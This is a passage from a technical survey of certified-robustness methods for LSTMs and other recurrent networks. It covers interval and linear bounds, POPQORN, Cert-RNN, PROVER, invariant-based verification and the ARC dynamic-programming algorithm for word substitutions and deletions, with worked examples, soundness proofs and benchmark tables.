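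Interval arithmetic also loosens the bounds by treating the coordinates of the hidden state as independent. In a simpler recurrent network, the hidden state could have two coordinates and turn by 45 degrees at each step, with no new input and no activation function. If the hidden state starts in the square where both coordinates lie in [−1, 1], eight steps bring the square back to where it began. But interval arithmetic draws a new upright box around the turned box at every step, which multiplies the width by √2, so after eight steps the box is 16 times too wide.

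Jia and colleagues suggest that such amplification makes interval bounds loose for recurrent networks. Their results for an LSTM trained on randomly substituted copies of IMDB reviews are consistent with this. The LSTM withstood their attack on 33.0% of reviews, but interval bounds certified none. With certified training, the two figures differed by only 1.7 points, so loose bounds at test time cannot explain most of the LSTM's remaining failures.

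They also tested whether an LSTM with tight bounds can remember a word over several positions. They generated sequences of 3 to 10 words and labelled each by whether its first and last words were the same. Every word in between could become any word in the vocabulary. After certified training on 4,000 sequences, an LSTM with a 300-dimensional hidden state reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. Before certified training, it needed 50 passes through the data with the ordinary loss, because otherwise training got stuck in a poor solution.

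A network can solve this task by storing the first word in coordinates where the forget gate stays near one and the input gate near zero. The middle words then add almost no width to the intervals, leaving little to damp. The result shows that interval bounds can remain tight across up to eight arbitrary words. It is weak evidence about film reviews, which are much longer and whose middle words affect the label. The first word, the last word and the sequence length also stayed fixed.

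### Enclosing the gate products between planes

An interval for fₜ · cₜ₋₁ doesn't record how the product depends on its two factors. Linear bounds keep part of this dependence. Because the graph of a product of two variables is a surface, these bounds are planes instead of lines. With f in [0.4, 0.6] and c in [−1, 2], as in the worked update, two such planes are

0.5f + 0.5c − 0.4 ≤ f · c ≤ 0.5f + 0.5c − 0.1.

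On their own, the planes put the product in [−0.7, 1.2], slightly looser than the interval [−0.6, 1.2]. They help when a later calculation uses c again, as in f · c − 0.5c. Interval arithmetic gives [−1.6, 1.7] for this expression, because it bounds the two terms separately. With the planes, the terms in c cancel, and the result is the exact range, [−0.2, 0.2].

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, applied this idea to LSTMs. Their verifier uses gradient descent to fit planes that bound the two kinds of product in an LSTM step, σ(v) · z and σ(v) · tanh(z). It then substitutes these planes backwards, as CROWN does with lines, until the bound is a linear function of the embeddings. If every coordinate of an embedding may change by up to ε, the largest value of this function is its value at the original input plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. A binary search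 finds the largest ε for which the bounds guarantee that the correct label scores highest.

The perturbation may affect every position or only one. Ko and colleagues tested the method on recurrent networks that read each handwritten digit from the MNIST image dataset as a sequence of slices. Fitting the planes was slow. On a server with 16 graphics processors, computing bounds for 1,000 images took about four hours for LSTMs that read 4 slices and a day for those that read 14.

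*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses zonotopes instead. A zonotope requires the upper and lower planes to be parallel, as they are in the example above. Half the gap between them, 0.15 in the example, becomes the coefficient of a new shared variable. A simple version of the method encloses the sigmoid, the tanh and their product one after another, which adds three new variables. The more precise version encloses σ(v) · tanh(z) directly and adds only one. It computes the planes without gradient descent, using formulas for nine cases that depend on the ranges of v and z.

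Du and colleagues compared the two verifiers on 1,000 correctly classified examples for each network. Only one slice could change at a time, and the certified radius of an image was the smallest ε among its slices. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The table gives mean radii and running times for networks with 32 hidden units (the paper counts the slices as layers):

| Network | Slices | POPQORN radius | Cert-RNN radius | POPQORN minutes | Cert-RNN minutes |
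|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 46.78 | 2.66 |
| LSTM | 2 | 0.0147 | 0.0176 | 150.00 | 8.42 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 551.70 | 29.24 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 1,522.77 | 90.99 |
| Simple recurrent | 2 | 0.0084 | 0.0157 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Simple recurrent | 14 | 0.0190 | 0.0270 | 1.44 | 13.44 |

For these LSTMs, Cert-RNN was 17 to 19 times faster. It certified a radius 23% larger with one slice but only 4% larger with seven, so its main advantage on longer sequences was speed. On simple recurrent networks, which have no gates, it certified larger radii but took longer.

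Du and colleagues also certified networks that read text. For an LSTM that classified film reviews of about 22 words, the mean certified radius was 0.0080 in each coordinate of a single word's embedding, and the computation took 41 hours. For an LSTM that detected malicious web addresses character by character, the computation took almost seven days. A change of 0.0080 per coordinate is probably too small to turn one word's embedding into another's, so these certificates provide little assurance about synonym substitutions. The paper lists word substitution only as a possible extension.

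### Choosing planes to suit the final bound

The planes that fit each product most closely don't necessarily give the tightest bound on the loss. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) therefore adjusts the planes to the input being certified. Its verifier, PROVER, builds several planes for each product, then searches for the best mixture of them.

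To build a lower plane, PROVER samples 100 points from the rectangle of possible factor values. A linear program finds the plane that stays below the product at all these points with the smallest total gap. The plane may still rise above the product between the sampled points, so PROVER computes the largest violation and lowers the plane by that amount, which makes it a sound lower bound. It finds the largest violation by checking the rectangle's corners and the points inside it or on its edges where the relevant derivatives are zero.

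PROVER repeats the procedure with samples from each of the four triangles formed by the rectangle's diagonals, which gives five candidate planes in all. Any weighted average of sound lower planes is also a sound lower plane if the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the weights within these limits to raise the lower bound on the correct label's lead. In a small example with one LSTM step and two labels, the planes from the whole rectangle gave a lower bound of −0.11. Refinement raised it to 0.01, which was enough for a certificate.

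Ryou and colleagues compared PROVER with POPQORN on ten MNIST images, using an LSTM with 32 hidden units that read each image as seven slices. For changes to the first slice, PROVER took 65 seconds per image without refinement and 348 seconds with it, while POPQORN took 2,160 seconds. Both versions of PROVER certified larger radii than POPQORN.

Their experiments suggest that the bounds loosen as they pass through more steps. The certified radius was smaller for early slices than for late ones, which they attribute to errors from early slices passing through more of the network. They also tried to certify 100 correctly classified images when every pixel could change by up to 0.01. With refinement, PROVER certified 91% when the network read four slices and 63% when it read seven. Looser bounds are a likely reason for the drop, but the seven-slice network may also have been less robust.

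Refinement helped most when certification was hard. For a two-layer LSTM and a perturbation of 0.013, PROVER certified 39% of images without refinement and 89% with it. PROVER could also handle an LSTM that had four layers of 256 units and classified movements from motion-sensor data.

The same paper certified classifiers of spoken words against noise, with a limit in decibels relative to the recording's peak amplitude. At −90 decibels, the noise reaches about one thirty-thousandth of that peak. The software that prepares a recording for the network squares numbers and takes logarithms. For spoken digits, replacing the linear bounds on these two operations with intervals cut the share of recordings certified without refinement from 86% to 61% at −90 decibels, and from 70% to 20% at −80. The share fell even though the later steps used planes, because the intervals had lost the dependence between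 quantities before the first LSTM step. On a harder task with 35 spoken words, PROVER with refinement certified 46% of recordings at −100 decibels.

### Invariants instead of one copy per position

POPQORN, Cert-RNN and PROVER process every position separately, so their work grows with the length of the sequence. Complete verifiers can unroll a recurrent network into a feed-forward network with one copy of the recurrent step for each position, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the unrolled network.

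Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid unrolling by proving an invariant. An invariant is a statement that is true before the first step and stays true after every further step. Take a network with a single neuron that starts at v₀ = 0 and follows the rule

vₜ = ReLU(vₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with every xₜ in [−3, 3].

We want to prove that v never exceeds 15 in the first five steps. The invariant vₜ ≤ 3t is true at the start. If vₜ₋₁ ≤ 3(t − 1), then one more step adds at most 3, so vₜ ≤ 3t. The bound therefore holds for any number of steps, and at t = 5 it equals 15.

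Their tool looks for such invariants automatically. For each neuron with memory, it proposes lower and upper bounds that change linearly with t. It then uses a verifier for feed-forward networks to check that one step preserves the bounds and that the bounds imply the desired property. If the bounds are too loose to imply the property, the tool tries tighter ones.

Jacoby and colleagues tested the tool on six speaker-recognition networks, each with about 220 neurons. They used 25 random inputs that stayed the same at every step, and allowed each coordinate to change by up to 0.01 at each step. Runs of 2 to 20 steps gave 2,850 problems. The tool proved 67% of them, with a median time of 5.39 seconds and a maximum of 5,701 seconds. On a smaller network, it solved a 180-step problem in 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours.

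These proofs are narrower than full robustness certificates, because each one shows only that the label with the second-highest score can't overtake the winner. The networks used ReLU and had no gates, and the paper leaves LSTMs to future work. The tool generally proved fewer properties as the number of steps rose. The linear bounds keep widening with t, whereas the neurons' actual values usually don't grow much.

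### Why insertions and deletions need more

Jia's interval method, POPQORN, Cert-RNN and PROVER all start from a set of possible vectors for each position. A substitution changes only the set at its own position, but a deletion moves every later word. In the phrase "to the movie", either of the first two words may drop out:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing deleted | to | the | movie |
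| "to" deleted | the | movie | (none) |
| "the" deleted | to | movie | (none) |

We could draw a box at each position around all the words that can appear there. The box at position 1 would contain "to" and "the", and the box at position 2 would contain "the" and "movie". Because some variants have two words and others three, we would also need to bound the loss after the second and third steps. These bounds would be sound but very loose, because the boxes join unrelated words and admit "the the", which is not a variant. With a deletion budget of δ, a box in the middle of a long text must contain δ + 1 consecutive words and all their substitutes. Insertions cause the same problem by shifting words to later positions.

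An invariant can cover every length up to a chosen maximum. But the basic form of Jacoby and colleagues' method places the same constraint on the input at every step. For a text, this constraint would have to allow any of its words at any position, which discards the word order.

A tighter approach is to run the interval calculation separately for each choice of deleted words, with boxes only for the substitutions. A 20-word sentence with up to two deletions then needs 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 runs, and with up to four deletions it needs 6,196. Many of these runs repeat work, since the calculations for two choices that differ only near the end of the sentence are identical up to that point.

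## Reusing the hidden states that variants share

An LSTM's hidden state depends only on the words read so far, so "to the movie" and "to the film" can share one stored state after "to the". Unlike interval arithmetic, this memoization loses no precision, because recomputing the state would give exactly the same result.

### The variants as a tree

The nine variants of "to the movie" form a tree in which each node adds one word. A path from the start to a node spells a prefix, meaning the first few words of one or more variants:

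```
start
├─ to
│  ├─ the
│  │  ├─ movie
│  │  ├─ film
│  │  └─ movies
│  ├─ movie
│  ├─ film
│  └─ movies
└─ the
   ├─ movie
   ├─ film
   └─ movies
```

Running the LSTM on each variant separately takes one cell evaluation (one LSTM step) per word. Three variants have three words and six have two, which makes 21 evaluations. With sharing, each node below the start needs one evaluation, which makes 12. The nine saved evaluations all belong to prefixes that several variants have in common:

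| Prefix | Variants that begin with it | Evaluations without sharing | Evaluations with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| to | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| the | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| to the | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| the nine complete variants | 1 each | 9 | 9 |
| Total | | 21 | 12 |

The saving depends on where the changes occur. Suppose that only one word of a 20-word sentence can change, and it has three possible forms. Running the three variants separately takes 60 evaluations. If the changeable word comes last, sharing reduces this to 22, because the first 19 words need only one pass. If it comes first, sharing saves nothing, because the variants differ from the start.

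### Grouping prefixes by exact budgets

The tree is easy to draw from a list of variants, but a large perturbation space has too many variants to list. Zhang and colleagues regard finding the shared prefixes without a list as the main difficulty. To solve it, they group prefixes by the information needed to continue them.

To extend a prefix correctly, we need to know how many words of the original we have processed and which transformations we have already used. The prefix's words alone are not enough, because the next word after "to" may be "the", or "movie" if we have deleted "the".

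ARC therefore splits the perturbation space by the exact number of times each transformation applies. A specification with budgets δ₁, …, δₙ splits into (δ₁ + 1) · … · (δₙ + 1) combinations. The example has four: no change, one deletion, one substitution, or one of each. For each combination S, the table entry

H(S, i, j)

is the set of hidden states after i output words, when the first j original words have been read and exactly the transformations in S have been used.

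For example, deleting one word from "to the" leaves "the" or "to", so H({one deletion}, 1, 2) contains the state after each word. The state after "to" also belongs to H(∅, 1, 1), where ∅ means that no transformation has been used. The vector is the same in both entries, but the next original word is "the" for H(∅, 1, 1) and "movie" for H({one deletion}, 1, 2).

Exact budgets also fix the length of the output. If transformation Tₖ replaces sₖ words with tₖ words and applies δₖ times, then an entry can contain a state only if

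i = j + Σ (tₖ − sₖ) · δₖ.

With one deletion, i must equal j − 1, so we need to compute only one value of i for each combination and each j.

Mistakes in this bookkeeping can loosen the bounds. Zhang reports that the original ARC software included some cases with three duplications when the budget was two. The certificates were still sound because they covered every allowed variant, but the extra cases made the bounds looser than necessary.

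### The recurrence and its proof

To compute an entry, consider what happened to xⱼ, the last original word read so far.

If no transformation touched xⱼ, the output ends with xⱼ. The words before it are a variant of the first j − 1 original words, made with the same transformations. We take each state in H(S, i − 1, j − 1) and feed xⱼ to the LSTM.

Otherwise, some transformation Tₖ replaced the sₖ words from position a = j − sₖ + 1 through j. The output then ends with one of the replacement strings r in fₖ(xₐ … xⱼ), and the words before r are a variant of the first j − sₖ original words, made with one fewer use of Tₖ. Starting from each state in the entry for that shorter prefix, we run the network on the words of r.

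Write S − Tₖ for S with one use of Tₖ removed, and LSTM(r, h) for the state after reading r from state h. If r is empty, LSTM(r, h) is just h. The recurrence is then

H(S, i, j) = {LSTM(xⱼ, h) : h in H(S, i − 1, j − 1)}

∪ {LSTM(r, h) : r in fₖ(xₐ … xⱼ), h in H(S − Tₖ, i − tₖ, j − sₖ)},

where the second line applies to every Tₖ in S whose match function accepts xₐ … xⱼ. An entry depends only on entries with fewer words or fewer transformations, so we can fill the table in order, starting from H(∅, 0, 0) = {h₀}, where h₀ is the initial hidden state.

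Zhang and colleagues prove by induction that the recurrence gives exactly the sets in the definition. The starting entry is correct, because reading no words and making no changes leaves the LSTM in state h₀. Now assume that all smaller entries are correct. Two things remain to check:

- Every state that the recurrence adds comes from a real variant. It extends a variant of a shorter prefix with either an untouched word or a permitted replacement, and the count of transformations comes out right.
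- The recurrence misses no variant. The last original word either stayed as it was or belonged to a replaced stretch, and the recurrence includes both possibilities.

The proof relies on the rule that transformations act on non-overlapping stretches of the original. If the stretches could overlap, the part before the last stretch might not be a variant of a shorter original prefix.

Every variant uses each transformation an exact number of times within its budget. The entries for all combinations of these counts after the last original word therefore contain the final hidden state of every variant and no others. Up to this point the method is as exact as trying every variant, so any looseness in ARC's bounds comes from the boxes that later replace these sets.

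### Filling the table for "to the movie"

Each prefix in the table below stands for the LSTM's hidden state after it reads that prefix. The number in brackets is how many cell evaluations the entry needs.

| Transformations used | "to" read (j = 1) | "to the" read (j = 2) | "to the movie" read (j = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | to (1) | to the (1) | to the movie (1) |
| one deletion | start (0) | the; to (1) | the movie; to movie (2) |
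| one substitution | empty | empty | to the film; to the movies (2) |
| one of each | empty | empty | the film; the movies; to film; to movies (4) |

The entry for one deletion at j = 2 holds two states. If "the" stayed, then "to" was deleted, so we read "the" from the start state, which takes one evaluation. If "the" was deleted, we copy the state after "to" from the row above, which takes no evaluations. For the entry for one of each at j = 3, we read "film" and "movies" from each of these two states, which takes four evaluations.

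The last column contains the final states of all nine variants, and the evaluations total 12, the number of nodes below the start of the tree. The recurrence doesn't always match the tree this closely. For example, if "to" could be doubled, the formula would process both words of "to to" from the start state, even though the table already contains the state after the first "to".

The table also omits states in the middle of a replacement. If a transformation turns "to the" into "the to", the table contains the state after "the to" but not the state after "the" alone. An LSTM that classifies from its last hidden state doesn't need the omitted state, but some LSTMs average all their hidden states or combine them through attention, which weights each state by its relevance. For these networks, Zhang and colleagues define a second table that also records the states after each word of an unfinished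 replacement.

### Why exact sharing is not enough

The 20-word sentence with four synonyms per word shows how little exact sharing helps when many words can change. After i words, the tree has one node for each way of making up to δ substitutions among them. Adding these up over all positions gives the number of evaluations:

| Budget for substitution | Variants | Evaluations without sharing | Evaluations with sharing |
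|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1,620 | 860 |
| 2 | 3,121 | 62,420 | 22,140 |
| 3 | 76,081 | 1,521,620 | 405,180 |
| 4 | 1,316,401 | 26,328,020 | 5,614,524 |
| no limit | about 9.5 × 10¹³ | about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |

With a budget of four, sharing cuts the number of evaluations by a factor of 4.7. This factor can never exceed the length of the longest variant, because each variant is a different node of the tree and needs at least one evaluation of its own, while running it separately takes only one evaluation per word. With no limit on substitutions, the number of evaluations therefore grows exponentially with the number of words, even with sharing. Jia and colleagues found as many as 10²⁷¹ variants for a single IMDB review.

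For a budget of two, the table has only 60 non-empty entries, including the start, but they hold 22,141 states. The entry for exactly two substitutions after all 20 words holds 3,040 of them. We cannot merge these states without losing exactness, because different words generally leave the LSTM in different states, which lead to different results as it reads on.

### A dynamic program for linear bounds

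A related table can keep a single number in each entry if the quantity to bound is a sum with one term per word. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, use such a table for word substitutions with a budget. Their software computes linear bounds of the kind that CROWN uses, but derives them automatically for any network structure. The result is a linear function of the word embeddings. For an upper bound on the loss, it has the form

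L ≤ b + W₁ · e(w₁) + … + Wₙ · e(wₙ),

where e(wₜ) is the embedding of the word at position t, and the number b and the coefficients Wₜ are fixed. What remains is to find the largest value of the right-hand side when at most δ words may change.

Xu and colleagues solve this by dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. Let g(i, j) be the largest value of b plus the first i terms when exactly j of the first i words have changed. The last of these words either stayed the same or became one of its substitutes w′, so

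g(i, j) = max{ g(i − 1, j) + Wᵢ · e(wᵢ), g(i − 1, j − 1) + max Wᵢ · e(w′) }.

The table starts from g(0, 0) = b and leaves out impossible cases, such as two changes in one word. The final bound is the largest of g(n, 0), …, g(n, δ). The paper states the formula for a lower bound, so it uses minima instead of maxima.

In the earlier "great plot" example, the linear bound was L ≤ −0.7x₁ + 2.2x₂ − 0.36, with x₁ = 0.8 for "great" or 1.0 for "superb", and x₂ = 0.1 for "plot" or 0.3 for "story". The table is

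| | No changes | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.36 | | |
| After word 1 | −0.92 | −1.06 | |
| After word 2 | −0.70 | −0.26 | −0.40 |

For one change after word 2, the two options are "superb plot" at −1.06 + 0.22 = −0.84 and "great story" at −0.92 + 0.66 = −0.26. The larger is −0.26, which certifies the label for a budget of one.

Keeping only the largest partial sum is safe because later words add the same amount to every partial sum. If one choice of early words is ahead by 0.1, it stays ahead by 0.1. The hidden states of an LSTM can't be ranked this way, because the effect of a later word depends on the current state. For the sum, sorting would also work because the terms are separate. The maximum is the value for the original text plus the δ largest positive gains, where each word's gain is the most that a substitution can raise its term.

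### How much the budget helped

Interval bounds for LSTMs cannot use a budget in this way. Huang and colleagues handled budgets with a convex hull that requires an affine first layer, which an LSTM does not have. Xu and colleagues therefore let every word change when they certified with intervals, whatever the budget.

They tested both kinds of bound on SST2. One network was an LSTM that reads in both directions. The other was a one-layer Transformer, which relates all positions to one another through attention. The certified training in the table used a budget of one substitution, and all figures are percentages:

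| Network and training | Bounds for certification | Accuracy on unchanged text | Certified accuracy, budget 1 | Certified accuracy, budget 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary | intervals | 84.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| LSTM, ordinary | linear | 84.9 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM, certified, intervals in the last stage | linear | 81.3 | 79.0 | 78.6 |
| LSTM, certified, linear bounds throughout | linear | 81.7 | 77.3 | 72.0 |
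| Transformer, ordinary | intervals | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Transformer, ordinary | linear | 82.0 | 65.0 | 38.7 |

Accounting for the budget made almost no difference to the LSTM whose training ended with interval bounds. That final stage trained it against any number of substitutions, so a budget of one was only slightly easier to certify than a budget of six. The budget mattered more for the LSTM trained with linear bounds throughout, and most for the ordinary Transformer. Part of the Transformer's fall from 65.0% to 38.7% may be a real loss of robustness, since changing more words gives more chances of an error. The linear bounds were too loose to certify anything for the ordinary LSTM, with or without a budget.

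### Whether the dynamic program is a special case of ARC

Zhang and colleagues describe this dynamic program as a special case of ARC in which the only transformation is substitution. They call g(i, j) "equivalent" to the box that ARC computes for H({j substitutions}, i, i). The two tables have the same layout. Both record how many words have been read and exactly how many have changed, distinguish an untouched last word from a replaced one, and combine the results for all counts up to the budget.

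Their contents differ, however. By the 2020 paper's definition, g(i, j) bounds part of a linear function of the embeddings, not a hidden state. Xu and colleagues compute linear bounds for the whole network, then use the table to find the worst substitutions. ARC runs the LSTM inside the table, one word at a time. An ARC entry therefore depends only on the words read so far, whereas g(i, j) also depends on later words, because they affect the coefficients.

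The equivalence would hold for a network that only kept a running sum, starting at b and adding Wᵢ · e(wᵢ) at each position. The upper end of ARC's interval for the sum would then be g(i, j). For an LSTM, the two methods generally give different bounds, and neither is guaranteed to be tighter. ARC loses precision when it puts boxes around hidden states, while the dynamic program loses precision through the linear bounds it uses. Zhang and colleagues compare the methods only in theory, so their experiments don't show which certifies more sentences.

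ARC covers more kinds of change than the dynamic program, which attaches one coefficient to each position and so cannot directly handle the shift in positions that a deletion causes. But the dynamic program works with more kinds of network, because a linear bound can come from a network that doesn't read from left to right.

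## Joining the stored states: the full ARC algorithm

Exact sharing becomes impractical on long texts because single table entries come to hold thousands of hidden states. ARC keeps the table but stores one box in each entry, so the work per entry no longer depends on how many states the box represents.

The states in an entry can share a box because the table already groups prefixes that have the same possible continuations. One interval step on the box can then replace an ordinary step for each state. States in different entries have different remaining words or budgets, so ARC keeps their boxes separate until the text ends.

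### Boxes in place of sets

Write Ĥ(S, i, j) for the box that replaces the set H(S, i, j), α(X) for the smallest box around a set X, and ⊔ for the join. LSTMᵃ is the interval version of the LSTM step, for which Zhang and colleagues use the rules of Jia and colleagues. The exact recurrence becomes

Ĥ(S, i, j) = LSTMᵃ(α({xⱼ}), Ĥ(S, i − 1, j − 1))

⊔ LSTMᵃ(α(fₖ(xₐ … xⱼ)), Ĥ(S − Tₖ, i − tₖ, j − sₖ)),

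with one term like the second line for every Tₖ in S whose match function accepts xₐ … xⱼ. An empty entry adds nothing to a join.

When the replacement strings have several words, α computes a separate box for each position. This is harmless if the rule allows every combination of the words. For example, one of Zhang and colleagues' film-review rules lets "the movie" become any other phrase made of "the", "this" or "a" followed by "movie" or "film". But if a rule allowed only "a film" and "the movies", the boxes would also include "a movies".

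The full algorithm has eight steps:

1. List every combination of exact counts that the budgets allow, in order of the total number of transformations used.
2. Store the initial state h₀ in Ĥ(∅, 0, 0) as a box of zero width.
3. Go through the original words from j = 1 to the last. At each word, take the combinations S in the listed order and compute the only possible output length i for each.
4. If Ĥ(S, i − 1, j − 1) is not empty, run one interval step on xⱼ from that box.
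5. For each transformation Tₖ in S that matches the words ending at xⱼ, run the interval LSTM over the boxes for its replacement strings, starting from Ĥ(S − Tₖ, i − tₖ, j − sₖ). If Tₖ is a deletion, copy that box instead.
6. Join the boxes from steps 4 and 5, and store the result as Ĥ(S, i, j).
7. After the last word, join the boxes of all combinations into a single box F̂.
8. Pass F̂ through the remaining layers and the loss. The upper end of the resulting interval is U. If U is negative, report a certificate, and otherwise report that the method cannot decide.

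Step 8 needs no special rule for the loss, because one can treat the loss as one more node at the end of the network, as Albarghouthi does.

### "To the movie" in seven interval steps

Suppose that the hidden state is a single number that starts at 0, and that reading a word with embedding e changes it from h to

0.5h + e.

Let the embeddings be 0.2 for "to", 0.4 for "the", 1.0 for "movie", 1.2 for "film" and 0.9 for "movies". As before, the budgets allow one deletion of "to" or "the" and one substitution for "movie". The table below gives each entry's box, with the number of interval evaluations in brackets:

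| Transformations used | "to" read (j = 1) | "to the" read (j = 2) | "to the movie" read (j = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 (1) | 0.5 (1) | 1.25 (1) |
| one deletion | 0 (0) | [0.2, 0.4] (1) | [1.1, 1.2] (1) |
| one substitution | empty | empty | [1.15, 1.45] (1) |
| one of each | empty | empty | [1.0, 1.4] (1) |

The first join happens in the entry for one deletion at j = 2. The state is 0.4 after "the" and 0.2 after "to", so the join is [0.2, 0.4]. From here, one evaluation with "movie" covers both "the movie" and "to movie". One evaluation with the box [0.9, 1.2] around "film" and "movies" covers four more variants:

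0.5 · [0.2, 0.4] + [0.9, 1.2] = [1.0, 1.4].

Joining the four boxes in the last column gives F̂ = [1.0, 1.45]. Suppose the correct label is positive and the loss is L = 0.8 − h. The loss then lies in [−0.65, −0.2], so U = −0.2 and ARC certifies all nine variants.

This takes seven interval evaluations, compared with 12 ordinary ones for exact sharing. But each interval evaluation takes about as much computation as two ordinary ones, so ARC does slightly more work than exact sharing for this short phrase. The boxes save work when an entry would otherwise hold many states.

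### Why the bound is sound

To show that ARC never certifies a false statement, we prove that every box contains the set it replaces:

H(S, i, j) ⊆ Ĥ(S, i, j).

The proof is by induction, in the order in which the algorithm fills the table. At the start, both sides contain only h₀. Now take any state in H(S, i, j) and assume that the inclusion holds for all earlier entries. By the exact recurrence, the state arose in one of two ways:

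- The last original word stayed as it was. The state is then LSTM(xⱼ, h) for some h in H(S, i − 1, j − 1). By assumption, h lies in the box for that entry. Since the interval step is sound, the new state lies in the box from step 4.
- A transformation Tₖ replaced the last stretch with a string r. The state is then LSTM(r, h), where h lies in the box for the earlier entry and each word of r lies in the box for its place. Applying the soundness of the interval step once for each word of r puts the new state in the box from step 5.

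The join contains both boxes, so it contains the state whichever box the state is in. Every variant uses some exact combination of transformations, so its final state lies in F̂. The rules for the remaining layers are sound too, so the variant's loss is at most U.

The argument requires only that the exact recurrence misses no variant. The exact recurrence also guarantees that every state comes from a real variant, but this is no longer true once boxes replace sets. The argument also works for networks other than LSTMs, as long as they carry a state from word to word and their step has a sound interval version.

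### What the algorithm costs

Exact budgets allow only one i for each j, so a 20-word sentence with up to two duplicated words needs at most 21 table entries per combination. A table indexed by every pair of i and j would grow with the square of the text's length. For the same sentence, whose outputs have up to 22 words, it would need 23 · 21 = 483 entries per combination, counting zero lengths.

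For one entry, the algorithm runs at most one evaluation for an untouched last word and tₖ evaluations for each transformation Tₖ. With N words, the number of interval evaluations is therefore at most

N · (δ₁ + 1) · … · (δₘ + 1) · (1 + t₁ + … + tₘ),

where m is the number of transformations. For fixed rules and budgets, this grows linearly with N. The actual number is lower because some entries are empty. Here it is for the 20-word sentence with four synonyms per word:

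| Budget for substitution | Variants | Ordinary evaluations, exact sharing | Interval evaluations, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 860 | 59 |
| 2 | 3,121 | 22,140 | 96 |
| 3 | 76,081 | 405,180 | 131 |
| 4 | 1,316,401 | 5,614,524 | 164 |
| no limit | about 9.5 × 10¹³ | about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 420 |

With 40 words and a budget of two, the figure in the last column would rise from 96 to 196. The number of synonyms per word doesn't affect this figure, because one box covers all of a word's synonyms.

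The counting in the last row is unnecessary because substitutions there have no limit. Jia and colleagues' method uses one box for each word and its substitutes, so it takes only 20 evaluations. When there is a limit, counting can only tighten the bounds, because the interval rules never return a larger box for a smaller input. Every ARC entry for a substitution budget therefore lies inside the box that Jia's method computes at the same position.

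ARC also reduces the work for deletions. On a 20-word sentence, running the interval calculation separately for each choice of up to two deleted words took 211 runs, or 3,820 interval steps. ARC covers the same choices in 57 steps, though its boxes may be looser. The 56-word review, with up to four stop-word deletions and two synonym substitutions, has 15 combinations of deletion and substitution counts, so by the formula ARC needs at most 1,680 interval evaluations. Running the 68,002 variants one by one would take more than 3.5 million ordinary evaluations.

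Zhang and colleagues state the cost as proportional to N · m · δ₁ · … · δₘ, which leaves out the "+ 1" that their count of combinations includes in each factor. The difference is large when many rules have a budget of one. Their specification for film reviews has four phrase rules with a budget of one each, and allows up to two synonym substitutions. The product of the budgets is 2, but there are 2⁴ · 3 = 48 combinations.

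The ARC paper treats the budget term as constant in practice because it is small for the specifications tested. Two rules with budgets of two each give nine combinations, and budgets of five each give 36. But ten rules with a budget of one each give 1,024, and ten rules with a budget of three each give over a million. The term also stops being constant if budgets grow with text length. If two rules may each change a tenth of the words, a 300-word text has 31² = 961 combinations, and a 600-word text has 61² = 3,721. The total cost then grows roughly with the cube of the length.

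### What a join can lose

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the join with the intervals [1, 2] and [10, 12], whose join is [1, 12]. Most of that interval belongs to neither part, and this can destroy a proof. Suppose the loss is

L(h) = 3 − |h − 6|,

which a network can compute with two ReLU neurons. On [1, 2] the loss is at most −1, and on [10, 12] it is also at most −1, so every state in both intervals gets the correct label. On [1, 12] the loss reaches 3, at h = 6, so certification fails.

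If the two intervals are the final boxes of different combinations, we can avoid this loss of precision by skipping step 7, which joins the boxes, and passing each box through the remaining layers separately. We certify the prediction if every upper bound is negative. This is sound because each variant's final state lies in the box for its own combination. It also certifies every prediction that joining would, because each final box lies inside F̂ and the interval rules never give a smaller box a higher upper bound.

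Separate checks leave the LSTM calculation unchanged and repeat only the remaining layers, once per combination. They also give partial results. If only the check for exactly two deletions fails, the others still prove the label for every variant that any other combination can produce. The published equations instead join the final boxes first.

Checking entries separately does not undo a join inside an entry. Suppose the two-dimensional hidden state is (1, 0) after "to" and (0, 1) after "the". With one deletion from "to the", both states belong to the same entry, and their join is the whole unit square. If the loss after these words were h₁ + h₂ − 1.5, it would be −0.5 for both states but 0.5 at the corner (1, 1), which no variant reaches. In a longer text, later steps would process the whole square and might reduce or amplify the imprecision added by the join.

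The worked example had neither problem. Its state had one coordinate, and the update rule increased with both the word's embedding and the previous state. Under these conditions, some variant reaches each end of each box, as "to movies" and "to the film" do for F̂. The loss was also highest at an end of the interval, so including the points in between did not raise the maximum loss. Neither condition on the state and update rule holds for an LSTM with 100 coordinates and gates that can either raise or lower the output.

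One could lose less precision by splitting an entry into several boxes, for instance one for each place where a deletion occurred. Splitting as far as possible leads back to a separate run for each choice of deletions. Another option, which Zhang and colleagues note, is to use zonotopes in ARC, which would keep some of the dependence between coordinates. But joining zonotopes requires a further design choice, because a bounded set always has a tightest box around it but may have no tightest zonotope. Albarghouthi gives the circle as an example.

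### Networks that read every hidden state

For an LSTM that averages all its hidden states or applies attention to them, we need a box for the state at every output position i, not only the last. The first table lacks the states in the middle of a replacement, so joining all its entries Ĥ(S, i, j) with the same i is not enough. For example, if a rule may swap the words of "to the" once, the box for i = 1 would omit the state after "the".

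The second table that Zhang and colleagues define for such networks, G, supplies the missing states. We can fill it from the finished entries of the first table. For each replacement string r with tₖ words, and each l from 1 to tₖ − 1, G(S, i, j) receives the states

LSTM(first l words of r, h), for h in H(S − Tₖ, i − l, j − sₖ).

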